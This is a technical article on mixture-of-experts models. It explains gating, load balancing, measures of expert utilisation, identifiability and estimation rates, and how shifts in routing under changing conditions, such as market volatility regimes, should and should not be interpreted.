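# Expert use in mixture-of-experts models: what routing patterns show about adaptation, and what they do not

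## How a gated network works and how expert use is counted

A mixture of experts is a model made up of several sub-models, called experts, and a gate that assigns each expert a weight for each input. The model's output is the weighted combination of the experts' outputs. The design dates from around 1990, and many of today's large language models use a version of it because it lets a model have far more parameters than it uses to process any one word. Researchers log the gate's weights to count how much each expert contributes under different conditions, and some interpret a shift in the counts as a sign of how the model adapts. However, two reasonable ways of counting can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

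### From competing networks to sparse layers

For an input x and N experts E₁ to E_N, the output is

y(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the gate weight of expert i. The gate usually computes a score hᵢ(x) for each expert and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x)), which makes every weight positive and the sum equal to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

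In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) tried to reduce interference, which occurs when one network learns several subtasks and the changes that help with one tend to damage another. They did this largely by changing how the training error was calculated. Earlier systems compared the experts' combined output with the target, so each expert learned to cancel the error left by the others, and many experts ended up active on every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's own output with the whole target and weighted the errors by the gate's proportions. Under that rule, an expert gains weight on a case if it does better than the weighted average and loses weight if it does worse, and the system tends to devote a single expert to each case. On a task of distinguishing four vowels, mixtures of four or eight very simple experts matched the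 accuracy of ordinary networks in about half as many passes through the data. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with weights near zero on all cases.

The same group published an early table of expert use in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991). Nowlan and Hinton trained ten experts on ten vowels from 75 speakers. The experts received only two resonance frequencies of the voice, while the gate received the speaker's identity. After training, they assigned each case to the expert with the largest gate weight. One expert was assigned 84.4% of the men, 17.8% of the women and none of the children. Another was assigned 86.7% of the children and 28.6% of the women, and four of the ten were assigned no cases.

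These early mixtures are dense, meaning every expert runs on every input, so computation grows with the number of experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made the mixture sparse through top-k routing. Its gate adds random noise to the scores, keeps the k highest, sets the others to minus infinity and then applies the softmax. The discarded experts get a weight of exactly zero, so they need not run. This let the team put thousands of experts into one layer of a language model while running only a handful at each position in the text.

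In current language models, which are mostly transformers, the experts are parallel feed-forward networks within a layer, and the gate is called a router. The router takes a token's hidden state (the vector that represents a word or piece of a word inside the network) and picks the experts for that token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, cut k, the number of experts picked per token, to 1. Most later designs instead moved towards more and smaller experts. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, lists Mixtral (2024) with 8 experts, of which 2 run per token, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) with 8 of 256, and Kimi K2 (2025) with 8 of 384. Each mixture-of-experts layer normally has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer has no particular relation to expert 5 in the next.

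Some models add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. DeepSeekMoE introduced them to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. Li notes that Qwen3 dropped them. Because a shared expert has a utilisation rate of 100% in every condition, counts of expert use cover only the routed experts and miss anything the shared experts contribute to handling a new condition. Counting is also complicated in LongCat-Flash, another model in the survey, because some of its "experts" return their input unchanged. When the router selects one of these, the model does less computation on the token.

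### Collapse and balancing

Without countermeasures, gates often come to select the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explain that the experts selected most often train faster and improve, so the gate selects them even more. When nearly everything goes to one or a few experts, the result is usually called routing collapse. In a model with 256 experts and no countermeasure, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load. With penalties against imbalance, that figure fell to between 1.07 and 1.47, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, fell from 39.8 to about 35.6. Small models can have the same problem. In *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) trained five experts on images of handwritten digits and found that the gate used only three.

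The standard countermeasure is a load-balancing loss, an extra term in the training objective. In the form that Fedus and colleagues use, it is

loss = α · N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that the router sends to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability it assigns to expert i over that batch, and α sets the strength of the loss (0.01 in the paper). Because fᵢ is based on a count, gradients cannot pass through it, so the loss corrects the router through Pᵢ. The more tokens an expert receives, the harder training pushes its probability down. With two experts, perfectly even use gives a loss of α. If the first expert receives 90% of the tokens at an average probability of 0.8, the loss is 2 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) × α, or 1.48α.

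DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses a different method, adding a bias to each expert's score that it raises for underused experts and lowers for overloaded ones. It uses the biased scores only to select experts and computes the gate weights from the unbiased scores. A token can therefore go to an expert whose unbiased score was not among the highest, because a higher-scoring expert had been overloaded.

### Selections and gate weights

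A utilisation rate measures how much a model uses an expert over a set of inputs. Two common versions are fᵢ, which counts how often the router selects expert i, and Pᵢ, which averages the expert's gate weights. When the router picks k experts per token, the selection rates add up to k, so Su and Liu (2026) divide them by k in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* to get shares that add up to 1.

The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a gate gives two experts weights of 0.51 and 0.49 on every input. The top-1 counts are then 100% and 0%, while the average gate weights are 51% and 49%. In a dense mixture, the average weight is the natural measure, and the counts are badly misleading because both experts contribute almost equally to every output. In a sparse model that runs only the top expert, the counts correctly show which expert ran, but the average weights are also useful because they show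 that a tiny change in the scores would have switched the expert.

In sparse models, "gate weight" can mean either the original probability or a rescaled value. Su and Liu rescale the weights of the selected experts to add up to 1, which would turn the 0.51 in the example into 1. Fedus and colleagues multiply the expert's output by the original probability, 0.51. Averaging probabilities before selection gives a different statistic from averaging rescaled weights after it, and it is not always clear which one is plotted in a paper.

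The gap also appears in real models, though it is smaller. Shazeer and colleagues call the sum of an expert's gate weights its importance and the number of examples it receives its load (for training they use a smooth estimate of that number). The two can differ because one expert can receive a few examples with large weights while another receives many with small ones. The researchers measured imbalance by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across experts divided by the mean. With a penalty on importance alone, the coefficient was 0.06 for importance and 0.17 for load. With a penalty on load alone, it was 0.04 for load and 0.22 for importance.

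A selected expert also does not always process the token. In the Switch design, each expert has a fixed capacity per batch, and tokens beyond that capacity, typically fewer than 1% of all tokens, skip the layer. Su and Liu count selections before any tokens are dropped.

### Entropy and the effective number of experts

A layer with 256 experts has 256 utilisation rates, which researchers usually want to summarise in one number. They commonly use Shannon entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is expert i's share of use. Entropy is 0 when one expert has the entire share and ln N when all N experts have equal shares. Dividing by ln N rescales it to between 0 and 1. *MoRE* (2026) does this with shares of token counts.

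Raising e to the power H turns entropy into an effective number of experts, an idea that comes from ecology. *Diversity from genes to ecosystems* defines an effective number as the number of equally frequent types that would produce the same index value as the real, uneven collection. Four experts with shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.94 and so an effective number of about 2.6. Ecologists have a family of such numbers, which differ in how much they discount rare types. The next member is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* describes as the inverse of the Simpson concentration. For the same four experts it is 1.9. Because the formulas give different values, an effective number of experts is hard to compare with other reported values unless its formula is stated.

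Entropy also does not depend on which expert holds which share, which is a worse limitation for studying adaptation. Suppose use is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) in one condition and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) in another. Most of the use has moved from the first expert to the second, but the entropy and the effective number of experts are unchanged.

Detecting the move requires a measure that compares the two distributions expert by expert. The simplest is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) = 0.6. This means that 60% of all use would have to move to different experts to turn one pattern into the other. Chance alone produces some distance, so two samples of 100 independent selections, both drawn from shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), will on average be about 0.08 apart.

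The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a related measure. It is the entropy of the two patterns pooled minus the average of their separate entropies. Here it is 1.19 − 0.94 = 0.25, and the maximum for two conditions is ln 2, about 0.69. *EntropyMoE* (2026) reports both concentration and divergence for a language model that works on patches of text instead of tokens. On average, the two busiest experts in a layer receive 89.1% of the assignments. The paper rightly reports the divergence between predictable and unpredictable patches in a separate column.

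### Undecided and certain gates

Average gate weights also don't show whether the gate treats inputs differently. Two experts each have an average weight of 0.5 if the gate gives both a weight of 0.5 on every input. The averages are the same if the gate gives the first expert a weight of 1 on half the inputs and the second a weight of 1 on the rest.

To separate the cases one computes entropy twice, once for the average weights and once for each input's own weights. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report both, and Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, do much the same under the names of global and local usage. The difference between the two is the mutual information between input and expert:

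I = H(average weights) − average of H(weights on each input)

The mutual information between input and expert measures how well the input predicts which expert the gate will favour. It equals the entropy of the average gate weights minus the average entropy of the weights for each input. With two experts used equally overall, it is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0 if the gate splits its weight evenly on every input, and ln 2 − 0 = ln 2 if the gate gives all its weight to one expert on each input.

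The result again depends on whether it is calculated from weights or selections. Su and Liu prove that under top-1 routing the second term is always zero, since each input has exactly one selected expert. Selections therefore make every gate look certain, even a third gate that gives the first expert a weight of 0.51 and the second 0.49 on half the inputs, and reverses those weights on the other half.

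| Gate | Weights on one half of the inputs | Weights on the other half | Average weights | Top-1 counts | Mutual information from weights | Mutual information from top-1 selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 (ties go to the first expert) | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly tied | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0.0002 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Certain | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

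The load-balancing loss is exactly α for all three gates, including the one that sends every token to the same expert. When the average probabilities are equal across experts, the loss does not depend on how many tokens each expert receives.

Trained gates can put nearly all their weight on one expert even when nothing in the architecture forces them to. In experiments with four experts, *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) reports an average per-input entropy of at most 0.166, where the maximum possible is 1.386. In two of the settings, the number of experts needed to cover 70% of the gate's weight averaged 1.03 and 1.07.

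Per-input entropy alone can also mislead in the other direction. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) studied a dense seven-expert model that classifies emotions in recorded speech. The model was trained without a balancing loss, and they diagnosed collapse from an effective number of 1.88 experts. That figure is the average of the per-input effective numbers; exponentiating the average entropy would have given about 1.6. A healthy gate that put all its weight on one expert for each recording, but used all seven equally often across recordings, would score 1.0 and look even more collapsed. The diagnosis holds up because Hussamuddin and Fayyaz also counted which expert had the largest weight on each recording. In the worst run, two experts took 99.1% of the recordings and three took none.

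Mutual information with the input also does not show what the gate responds to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore computed the mutual information between the expert and the class of the image. The same calculation works for any label, including the condition under which an input arose. When two conditions are equally common, the mutual information between condition and expert equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their patterns of expert use. A gate's choice of expert can have mutual information of ln 2 with the input and 0 with the condition. This would happen in a forecasting model whose gate sends Mondays to one expert and Tuesdays to the other, if calm and turbulent markets were equally common on both days.

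## What a change in expert use could mean

Suppose that the gate of a forecasting model does favour one expert in calm markets and another in turbulent ones. It is tempting to conclude that the model copes with turbulence by shifting work to a sub-model it already has. One might call this regime re-weighting, but the phrase has no settled definition. A workable one adds a condition c, such as calm or turbulent, to the formula for a mixture:

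y(x, c) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x, c) · Eᵢ(x)

Regime re-weighting means that the weights gᵢ(x, c) change between conditions while the experts' functions Eᵢ stay the same. If Eᵢ also depended on c, the experts would have changed too, and the model would have adapted at least partly by relearning.

The condition can change the weights without changing the gate's parameters. In *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting*, Ye (2026) uses a gate that takes two measures of current volatility and each stock's features as inputs, so the weights change when those inputs change. Ye calls this "state-dependent reweighting". In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) instead change the gate's rule, leaving the experts as they are, when the model is used on a population that differs from the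 one it was trained on. Both procedures fit the definition, even though only the second changes the gate's rule.

### The four claims

A researcher who reads a shift in expert use as structured adaptation, meaning orderly selection among existing sub-models, is making four claims:

1. Association: expert use differs between the conditions on comparable inputs.
2. Function: the experts that gain use compute something different from those that lose it, and something that suits the new condition.
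3. Stability: each expert's own function is the same in both conditions.
4. Causation: holding the weights at their old values removes the adaptation.

Counts of expert use are direct evidence only of association, and even showing association requires comparable inputs, which take some work to find. Ye's design helps because the experts read only the stock's features, while the gate also reads the volatility measures. A researcher can therefore keep the features fixed, change the volatility measures and see how the gate's weighting of the experts changes. In most mixtures, the gate and the experts read the same input, so the researcher has to match inputs on anything else that might affect the routing, such as the day of the week or the topic of a text.

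The function claim requires knowing which expert suits which input. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the best expert for an input as the one whose output is closest to the true value, and evaluates a gate by how well its weights match that assignment. This definition works less well when a blend beats every single expert, a case the paper also covers. For example, if the true value is 2.6 and two experts output 1 and 3, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give exactly 2.6, while the nearer expert alone is off by 0.4.

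Experts may also differ little from one another. *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), a study of models that predict the behaviour of physical systems, notes that experts tend to become generalists when training mixes all the operating conditions. A gate can still shift its weights among generalists, but this has little effect on the model's output.

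Experts are stable when the same frozen model is run on two datasets. If training continues between the two measurements, stability is no longer guaranteed, and the expert that gains use may also be the one that training has changed most. In one experiment, the system-identification study trained the experts on different regimes, froze them to keep them stable, and then compared rules for weighting them, so any difference in error had to come from the weighting.

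Establishing causation requires an intervention, in which someone sets the weights and reruns the model. *Hierarchical Regime-Conditioned Dynamics for Spatiotemporal Graphs* (2026) describes a simulation model that allows this. The model normally selects one expert at each step, but a user can fix the selection to simulate how events would unfold under a single regime.

A mixture's forecast can change even when the gate's weights and the experts' functions are fixed, because the inputs can change. Suppose two experts forecast next month's volatility from this month's, r. Expert A forecasts r and expert B forecasts 1.1r. In calm markets r is 1 and the gate gives A a weight of 0.9 and B the rest, so the forecast is 1.01. In turbulent markets r is 3 and A's weight drops to 0.2, so the forecast is 3.24. The model has adapted, and its gate has moved most of the weight from A to B while the experts'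 functions have stayed the same. But with A's weight held at 0.9, the forecast in turbulent markets would still be 3.03. Re-weighting therefore accounts for 0.21 of the 2.23 rise, or about 9%. The rest comes from fixed experts responding to a changed input, which is neither re-weighting nor relearning. Ye's experts could respond this way too, since their inputs include each stock's own recent volatility.

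### The mix of inputs and the gate's rule

Even the association claim can be false when a utilisation rate has changed a lot. Suppose a gate gives expert A a weight of 0.9 on calm inputs and 0.2 on turbulent ones. In a year when 80% of the inputs are calm, A's utilisation rate, measured as average gate weight, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. In a year when 30% are calm, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A's utilisation rate has almost halved, although the gate still gives A the same weight on each kind of input.

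The gate in this example distinguishes calm from turbulent inputs, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.2 may well be worth studying. The fall from 0.76 to 0.41 reflects only a change in how often each kind of input came up, so it gives no further evidence about the gate.

In general, let p(s) be the share of inputs of kind s, and w(s) the average weight that the gate gives to an expert on inputs of that kind. The expert's use is U = Σₛ p(s) · w(s), and a change in use splits exactly into two parts:

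U_new − U_old = Σₛ [p_new(s) − p_old(s)] · w̄(s) + Σₛ p̄(s) · [w_new(s) − w_old(s)]

The bars mark averages of the old and new values. The first sum is the part due to the mix of inputs, and the second is the part due to the gate's rule. Demographers use the same split to compare death rates between populations with different age distributions.

Each case in the table starts from the first year above, with 80% calm inputs, weights of 0.9 and 0.2, and a utilisation rate of 0.76.

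| What changes | Calm inputs afterwards | A's weight afterwards (calm / turbulent) | A's use afterwards | Part from the mix | Part from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix | 30% | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.41 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Only the rule | 80% | 0.45 / 0.25 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 30% | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.76 | −0.225 | +0.225 |

A change in the gate's rule can have the same effect on an expert's total use as a change in the mix of inputs. If both change, the total may stay the same, so a flat utilisation rate is not evidence that the rule is unchanged.

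The split depends on how finely the inputs are sorted. Suppose half the turbulent inputs are mild and half are severe, and A's average weight is 0.4 on the mild ones and 0 on the severe ones, which gives 0.2 overall. If every turbulent input in the new year is severe, A's average weight on turbulent inputs falls to 0. The formula counts this as a change in the gate's rule, although only the mix within the turbulent group has changed. The gate of a frozen model is a fixed function of its input, so if the inputs are sorted finely enough, any change in expert use comes from the mix.

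When expert use changes in a frozen model, the researcher has to determine which property of the inputs changed and whether it is the one they had in mind. This is hard in language models because the router's input is a hidden state that depends on the surrounding text, and shifts in expert use may simply follow the geometry of those hidden states.

### How far the experts differ

A shift in expert use affects a model's behaviour only to the extent that the experts' outputs differ. For example, suppose A's use falls from 0.76 to 0.41 and both experts output constants. If A outputs 1.0 and B outputs 1.1, the average output rises from 1.024 to 1.059, a change of 0.035. If B outputs 3 instead, the average rises from 1.48 to 2.18, a change of 0.70, which is 20 times as large for the same shift in use.

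When outputs depend on the input, the comparison has to be made input by input. For two experts whose functions stay fixed, a change Δg_A(x) in A's weight changes the output by

Δy(x) = Δg_A(x) · [E_A(x) − E_B(x)]

Expert use can change without changing the output, because experts that differ greatly on average may still agree on the inputs where the weight moved. The output can also change while use stays the same. Suppose a gate sends half of its inputs to an expert that outputs 1 and the other half to an expert that outputs 3, then swaps the two halves. Each expert still receives 50% of the inputs, but every output changes by 2.

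The experts may also contribute much less to the output than other components do. In Ye's model, a base network makes the forecast, the experts add corrections, and a training penalty keeps the combined correction small. The gate could move all its weight from one correction to another and barely change the forecast. Interpreting utilisation rates therefore requires a measure of how much the experts' outputs differ on the inputs in question.

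### What the data cannot fix

Different combinations of gate and experts can fit the same data equally well, in which case statisticians say that the model is not identified. What a particular trained network computes is still unambiguous, because anyone with access to it can read its gate and experts exactly. The lack of identification causes difficulty when a researcher takes the experts to correspond to regimes in the world, or compares networks from separate training runs.

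The simplest ambiguity is that the experts' numbering is arbitrary. Renumbering the experts and reordering the gate's scores to match leaves every output the same, so expert 3 in one run need not correspond to expert 3 in another. Four experts can be numbered in 24 ways, and eight in 40,320. Averaging the use of "expert 3" over many runs would blur any pattern. Ye trained each model from 30 random starting points and sorted the experts within each run before comparing them.

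Sorting can also mislead, because it puts experts in order even when the differences between them are noise. In the sorted results, the experts most strongly tied to volatility typically have correlations of opposite sign. Some of this opposition is unavoidable because the weights add up to 1, so when one expert's weight rises, the total weight of the others must fall. The size and consistency of the correlations are more informative than their signs.

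The gate's scores are also ambiguous. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. This holds even if the amount varies with the input. For example, let v be volatility. A gate that scores expert A at 2 + v and expert B at 1 gives the same weights as one that scores A at 2 and B at 1 − v. The first gate seems to respond to volatility by promoting A and the second by demoting B, but the two are equivalent.

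Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* that, for experts with normally distributed errors and under certain conditions, these shifts and the relabelling are the only ways to change the parameters without changing the model's predicted distribution. They remove the shift by setting one expert's gate parameters to zero. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) avoid the problem in *REALM* by interpreting their gate's coefficients only as contrasts between regimes. The shifts don't affect utilisation rates, which are calculated from the gate's weights rather than its scores.

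A further ambiguity affects models with a shared base, such as Ye's. When the gate weights add up to 1, one can add any function h(x) to the base and subtract it from every expert:

b(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · rᵢ(x) = [b(x) + h(x)] + Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · [rᵢ(x) − h(x)]

A base of 2 with corrections of −1 and +1 is the same model as a base of 1 with corrections of 0 and +2. Expert A lowers the forecast in the first version and does nothing in the second, so whether it "handles calm markets" depends on how the forecast is divided between the base and the corrections. The same problem arises with the shared experts of some language models. Fitting the shared part first and the routed experts afterwards need not recover the true shared part, as He and colleagues point out, because the routed parts may overlap with it. The two-stage method needs an extra rule, such as requiring the routed parts to be uncorrelated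 with the shared part. Ye trains the base first and then freezes it, so the order of training determines the division.

The most basic ambiguity is that mixtures can compute the same function while dividing the work differently between the gate and the experts. For example, two mixtures can both compute f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1. The first has two constant experts, which output 0 and 1, and its gate gives the expert that outputs 1 a weight of x. The second has two identical experts that both output x, and its gate always weights them equally. As x increases from 0 to 1, the first mixture shifts all its weight from one expert to the other, while the second mixture's weights stay the same.

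This freedom is very general. He and colleagues cite a theorem that a softmax gate over constant experts, whose outputs don't depend on the input, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough experts. They prove that the same holds when the gate runs only the top k experts. A fixed number of experts limits how close the approximation can get. For functions of one variable on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most L, M constant experts with top-1 routing can keep the error within L/(2M), so eight experts can keep it within L/16.

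A gate can thus account for most of a model's predictive power. Cheng and colleagues give this as a reason not to train the gate and experts together if one wants to interpret them. They instead group inputs by which units are active in a simplified copy of a trained network, fix the groups, and then fit one linear expert to each.

Another remedy is to give the gate and the experts different information. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024), a study of language classifiers, takes from the statistical literature the condition that predictors should affect the outcome and the mixture weights in different ways. Ye's model sends the volatility measures only to the gate, but the gate also reads the stock features, so the separation is only partial.

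The theorem of Bariletto and colleagues does not clearly rule out this freedom in large neural networks, because they do not obviously meet any of its assumptions. It assumes that the gate's scores are linear in the input, that the experts come from a specified family and all differ, and that each observation comes from one expert plus noise, so the spread of outcomes carries information about the separate experts. An older survey, *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), reaches a similarly favourable result provided that the gate's own parameters can be determined, a condition that large neural networks do not obviously meet either.

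### How slowly the experts emerge

Even where the gate and experts are identified in principle, estimating them accurately may take a very large amount of data. Theorists study this by assuming that n observations come from a true mixture and asking how fast the error of the fitted parameters shrinks as n grows. In most ordinary statistical problems, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. In the model of Bariletto and colleagues, the parameter error shrinks at this rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, for many kinds of expert, including linear ones, when the fitted model has the same number of experts as the true mixture.

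In practice nobody knows the right number, and people fit too many. Several fitted experts can then gather around one true expert with errors in opposite directions that cancel in the combined output. The data fix their total weight but hardly say how to divide it. Softmax gates can add to the trouble, because a change in the gate may imitate a change in an expert. In the same model with linear experts, let α be an expert's gate slope, β₁ its own slope and β₀ its intercept, and let F be its unnormalised contribution to the predicted distribution. Then

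∂F/∂β₁ = ∂²F/∂α∂β₀

A small change in the expert's slope has the same effect as a joint change in the gate's slope and the expert's intercept. Errors in the gate can therefore offset errors in the expert while barely worsening the fit.

The resulting rates are very slow. For the linear case, Bariletto and colleagues give powers of 1/8 and 1/12, and the slower rate applies when more fitted experts share one true expert. *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo, 2024) considers a harder setting, in which the data contain only the combined output plus noise. Experts that are small neural networks do reasonably well there, but the error for polynomial experts, and for experts whose output does not depend on the input, may shrink only like 1/log n.

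| Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve it | Case under a softmax gate |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | Right number of linear experts, normally distributed errors |
| n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much | Too many experts, each a small neural network |
| n^(−1/8) | 256 times as much | Too many linear experts, normally distributed errors |
| n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times as much | The same, with more fitted experts per true expert |
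| 1/log n | The square of the old sample size | Too many experts, some polynomial or independent of the input, combined output only |

In the last case, someone with 1,000 observations would need a million to halve the error. Yet the error of the combined prediction shrinks at close to n^(−1/2) in every case. A mixture can therefore forecast very well while its experts and gate are still far from the true ones, so accurate forecasts are poor evidence that a model has found the real regimes.

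Classification shows the same pattern. *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the worst-case rate is slower than any power of n when the output of one true expert does not depend on the input. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (2026) simulated such a case, with two true experts and three or four fitted ones, and found rates faster than this worst case. Under a softmax gate, the error shrank roughly like n^(−0.3), so halving it took about ten times the data. Under a sigmoid gate, which converts each score to a weight separately, the error shrank at about n^(−0.5), though the study measured error differently for each gate.

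Similar experts also slow the estimation of the gate's parameters. *Improving Minimax Estimation Rates for Contaminated Mixture of Multinomial Logistic Experts* (2026) simulated a frozen expert paired with a new one that training adjusts. When the two computed nearly the same function, the error in the gate's parameters shrank only at about n^(−0.33), where n is the sample size. Moving weight between near-identical experts hardly changes the output, so the data provide little information about how the gate divides that weight.

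Surplus experts may help training, however. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) proves that training succeeds from a randomly initialized gate if the number of fitted experts exceeds the true number, m, by a factor of about log m and the true clusters of inputs are far enough apart. In the paper's experiments, the gate then mostly used about m experts without a load-balancing penalty, and more with one. A language model trained with such a penalty may therefore use many experts even when the data contain only a few distinct patterns, so the number of experts in use is a poor guide to the number of regimes.

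All of these results assume that the data come from a true mixture of experts, and they concern recovering that mixture. Internet text does not come from a mixture of 256 experts, so the numerical rates do not apply to language models. The underlying problem still does, because a model can fit the data well with many different ways of dividing the work between the gate and the experts.

### When re-weighting is exactly right

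In one situation, re-weighting is in theory the only adaptation needed. Prashant and colleagues consider a hidden category Z that influences both the inputs X and the outcome Y. In one of their datasets, Y is whether a person has a job, X holds features such as education and age, and Z is whether the person has a disability, which the model is never given. The frequencies of the categories change between training and use, but within each category the distribution of inputs and the relation between inputs and outcome stay the same.

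The best prediction is then a mixture of experts:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Z = z | X) · P(Y | X, Z = z)

The gate estimates how probable each category is given the input, and each expert predicts the outcome within one category. By assumption the experts remain correct after the change. By Bayes' rule, P(z | x) is proportional to P(x | z) · P(z), and only P(z) has changed, so the new gate weight is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the new frequency to the old and then rescaled to add up to 1:

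g_new(z | x) = g_old(z | x) · r(z) / Σ_z′ g_old(z′ | x) · r(z′), where r(z) = P_new(z) / P_old(z)

For a softmax gate, multiplying a weight by r(z) is the same as adding log r(z) to its score, so the whole adaptation is one added constant per expert. Candocia and colleagues derive the same structure for their model, where each expert's frequency enters the gate only through a constant term.

A market example shows how this affects expert use. Suppose 80% of days are calm and 20% are turbulent, and the gate's only input is whether an indicator reads low or high. The indicator reads low on 90% of calm days and 30% of turbulent ones. Bayes' rule gives the calm expert a weight of 0.92 on a low reading and 0.36 on a high one. Its average weight is 0.80, which equals the share of calm days.

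If the share of calm days falls to 30%, the ratios are 0.375 for calm and 3.5 for turbulent, and the calm expert's correct weight drops to 0.56 on a low reading and 0.06 on a high one. If the calm expert forecasts a volatility of 1 and the turbulent expert 3, the forecast after a low reading should rise from 1.15 to 1.88, because a low reading is now much more likely to come from a turbulent day.

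The calm expert's average weight falls to 0.30 under the correct new rule. Even under the old rule, it would have fallen to 0.63 because low readings have become rarer. A frozen gate would therefore show a sizeable shift in expert use, due entirely to the changed mix of inputs, but still adapt much less than it should.

We can still use that insufficient shift to work out how the frequencies have changed. Under the old rule, the calm expert's weight averages 0.867 on calm days and 0.531 on turbulent days, so an overall average of 0.63 implies that 30% of days are calm. Prashant and colleagues estimate the ratios r(z) by a method of this kind, which needs new inputs but no new outcomes.

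To learn the hidden categories, they need either an observed stand-in for Z, such as public insurance coverage when Z is disability, or data from several sources with different frequencies. The stand-in must be unrelated to the inputs within each category. For each category, there must also be some inputs that make it more than 50% likely, and recovery is more accurate the closer that probability is to 1. Even then, they recover the categories only up to relabelling.

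On artificial data with three hidden categories, whose frequencies moved from 15%, 35% and 50% to 70%, 20% and 10%, the method reached 89.6% accuracy, against 52.3% for the best of seven alternatives. The gains were smaller on five prediction tasks from US census data. The method predicted long commutes with 65.8% accuracy, against 56.2% for the best alternative, and predicted whether people had moved house with 75.8% accuracy, against 75.5%. These results compare whole methods. None compares the old and new gates using the same experts, which would test whether the change in routing caused the gains.

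The derivation also shows the limits of re-weighting. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes within a category, the experts are wrong, and no set of weights is guaranteed to correct for that. A category that never occurred in training has no expert and no defined ratio. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, two experts that forecast volatilities of 1 and 3 can only produce a combined forecast between those values. If a crisis drives volatility to 5, the gate can do no better than put all its weight on the expert that forecasts 3.

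## Forecasting and control models whose gates follow changing conditions

Researchers began using gates to identify regimes, or distinct patterns of behaviour, in the 1990s. *Nonlinear gated experts for time series* (Weigend, Mangeas and Srivastava, 1995) studied series that switch between regimes, using neural networks for both the gate and the experts. Each expert forecasts the next value and learns an estimate of the noise level in its own regime. The gate estimates each expert's probability from the current inputs, whereas in a hidden Markov model, the usual alternative, that probability depends on the previous regime.

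The widths matter because the best forecast can be the same in two regimes. Suppose two experts both forecast 0, one with a noise level (standard deviation) of 1 and the other with 3, and the gate weights them equally. If the errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the low-noise expert 73% of the credit for an outcome of 0.5, but only 0.2% for an outcome of 4. Training therefore pushes one expert to specialise in calm periods and the other in turbulent ones. The gate sets the weights before the outcome is known, so it has to predict from the inputs alone which kind of period is coming.

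Weigend and colleagues tried the method on the light intensity of a chaotic laser, France's daily electricity demand, and an artificial series that switched at random between two processes. They concluded that the gate correctly discovers the regimes, that the widths help to characterise them, and that the mixture overfits less than a single network. Only the artificial series had a known sequence of regimes to check the gate against. A year later, Weigend and Srivastava (1996) wrote in *Modeling, learning, and meaning* that the search for the switching process is ill-defined for many series, because there is often no obvious way to tell the subprocesses apart. More recent studies usually have no record of the true regimes either, so they compare the gate weights with something measurable, such as market volatility.

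### A gate that tracks market volatility

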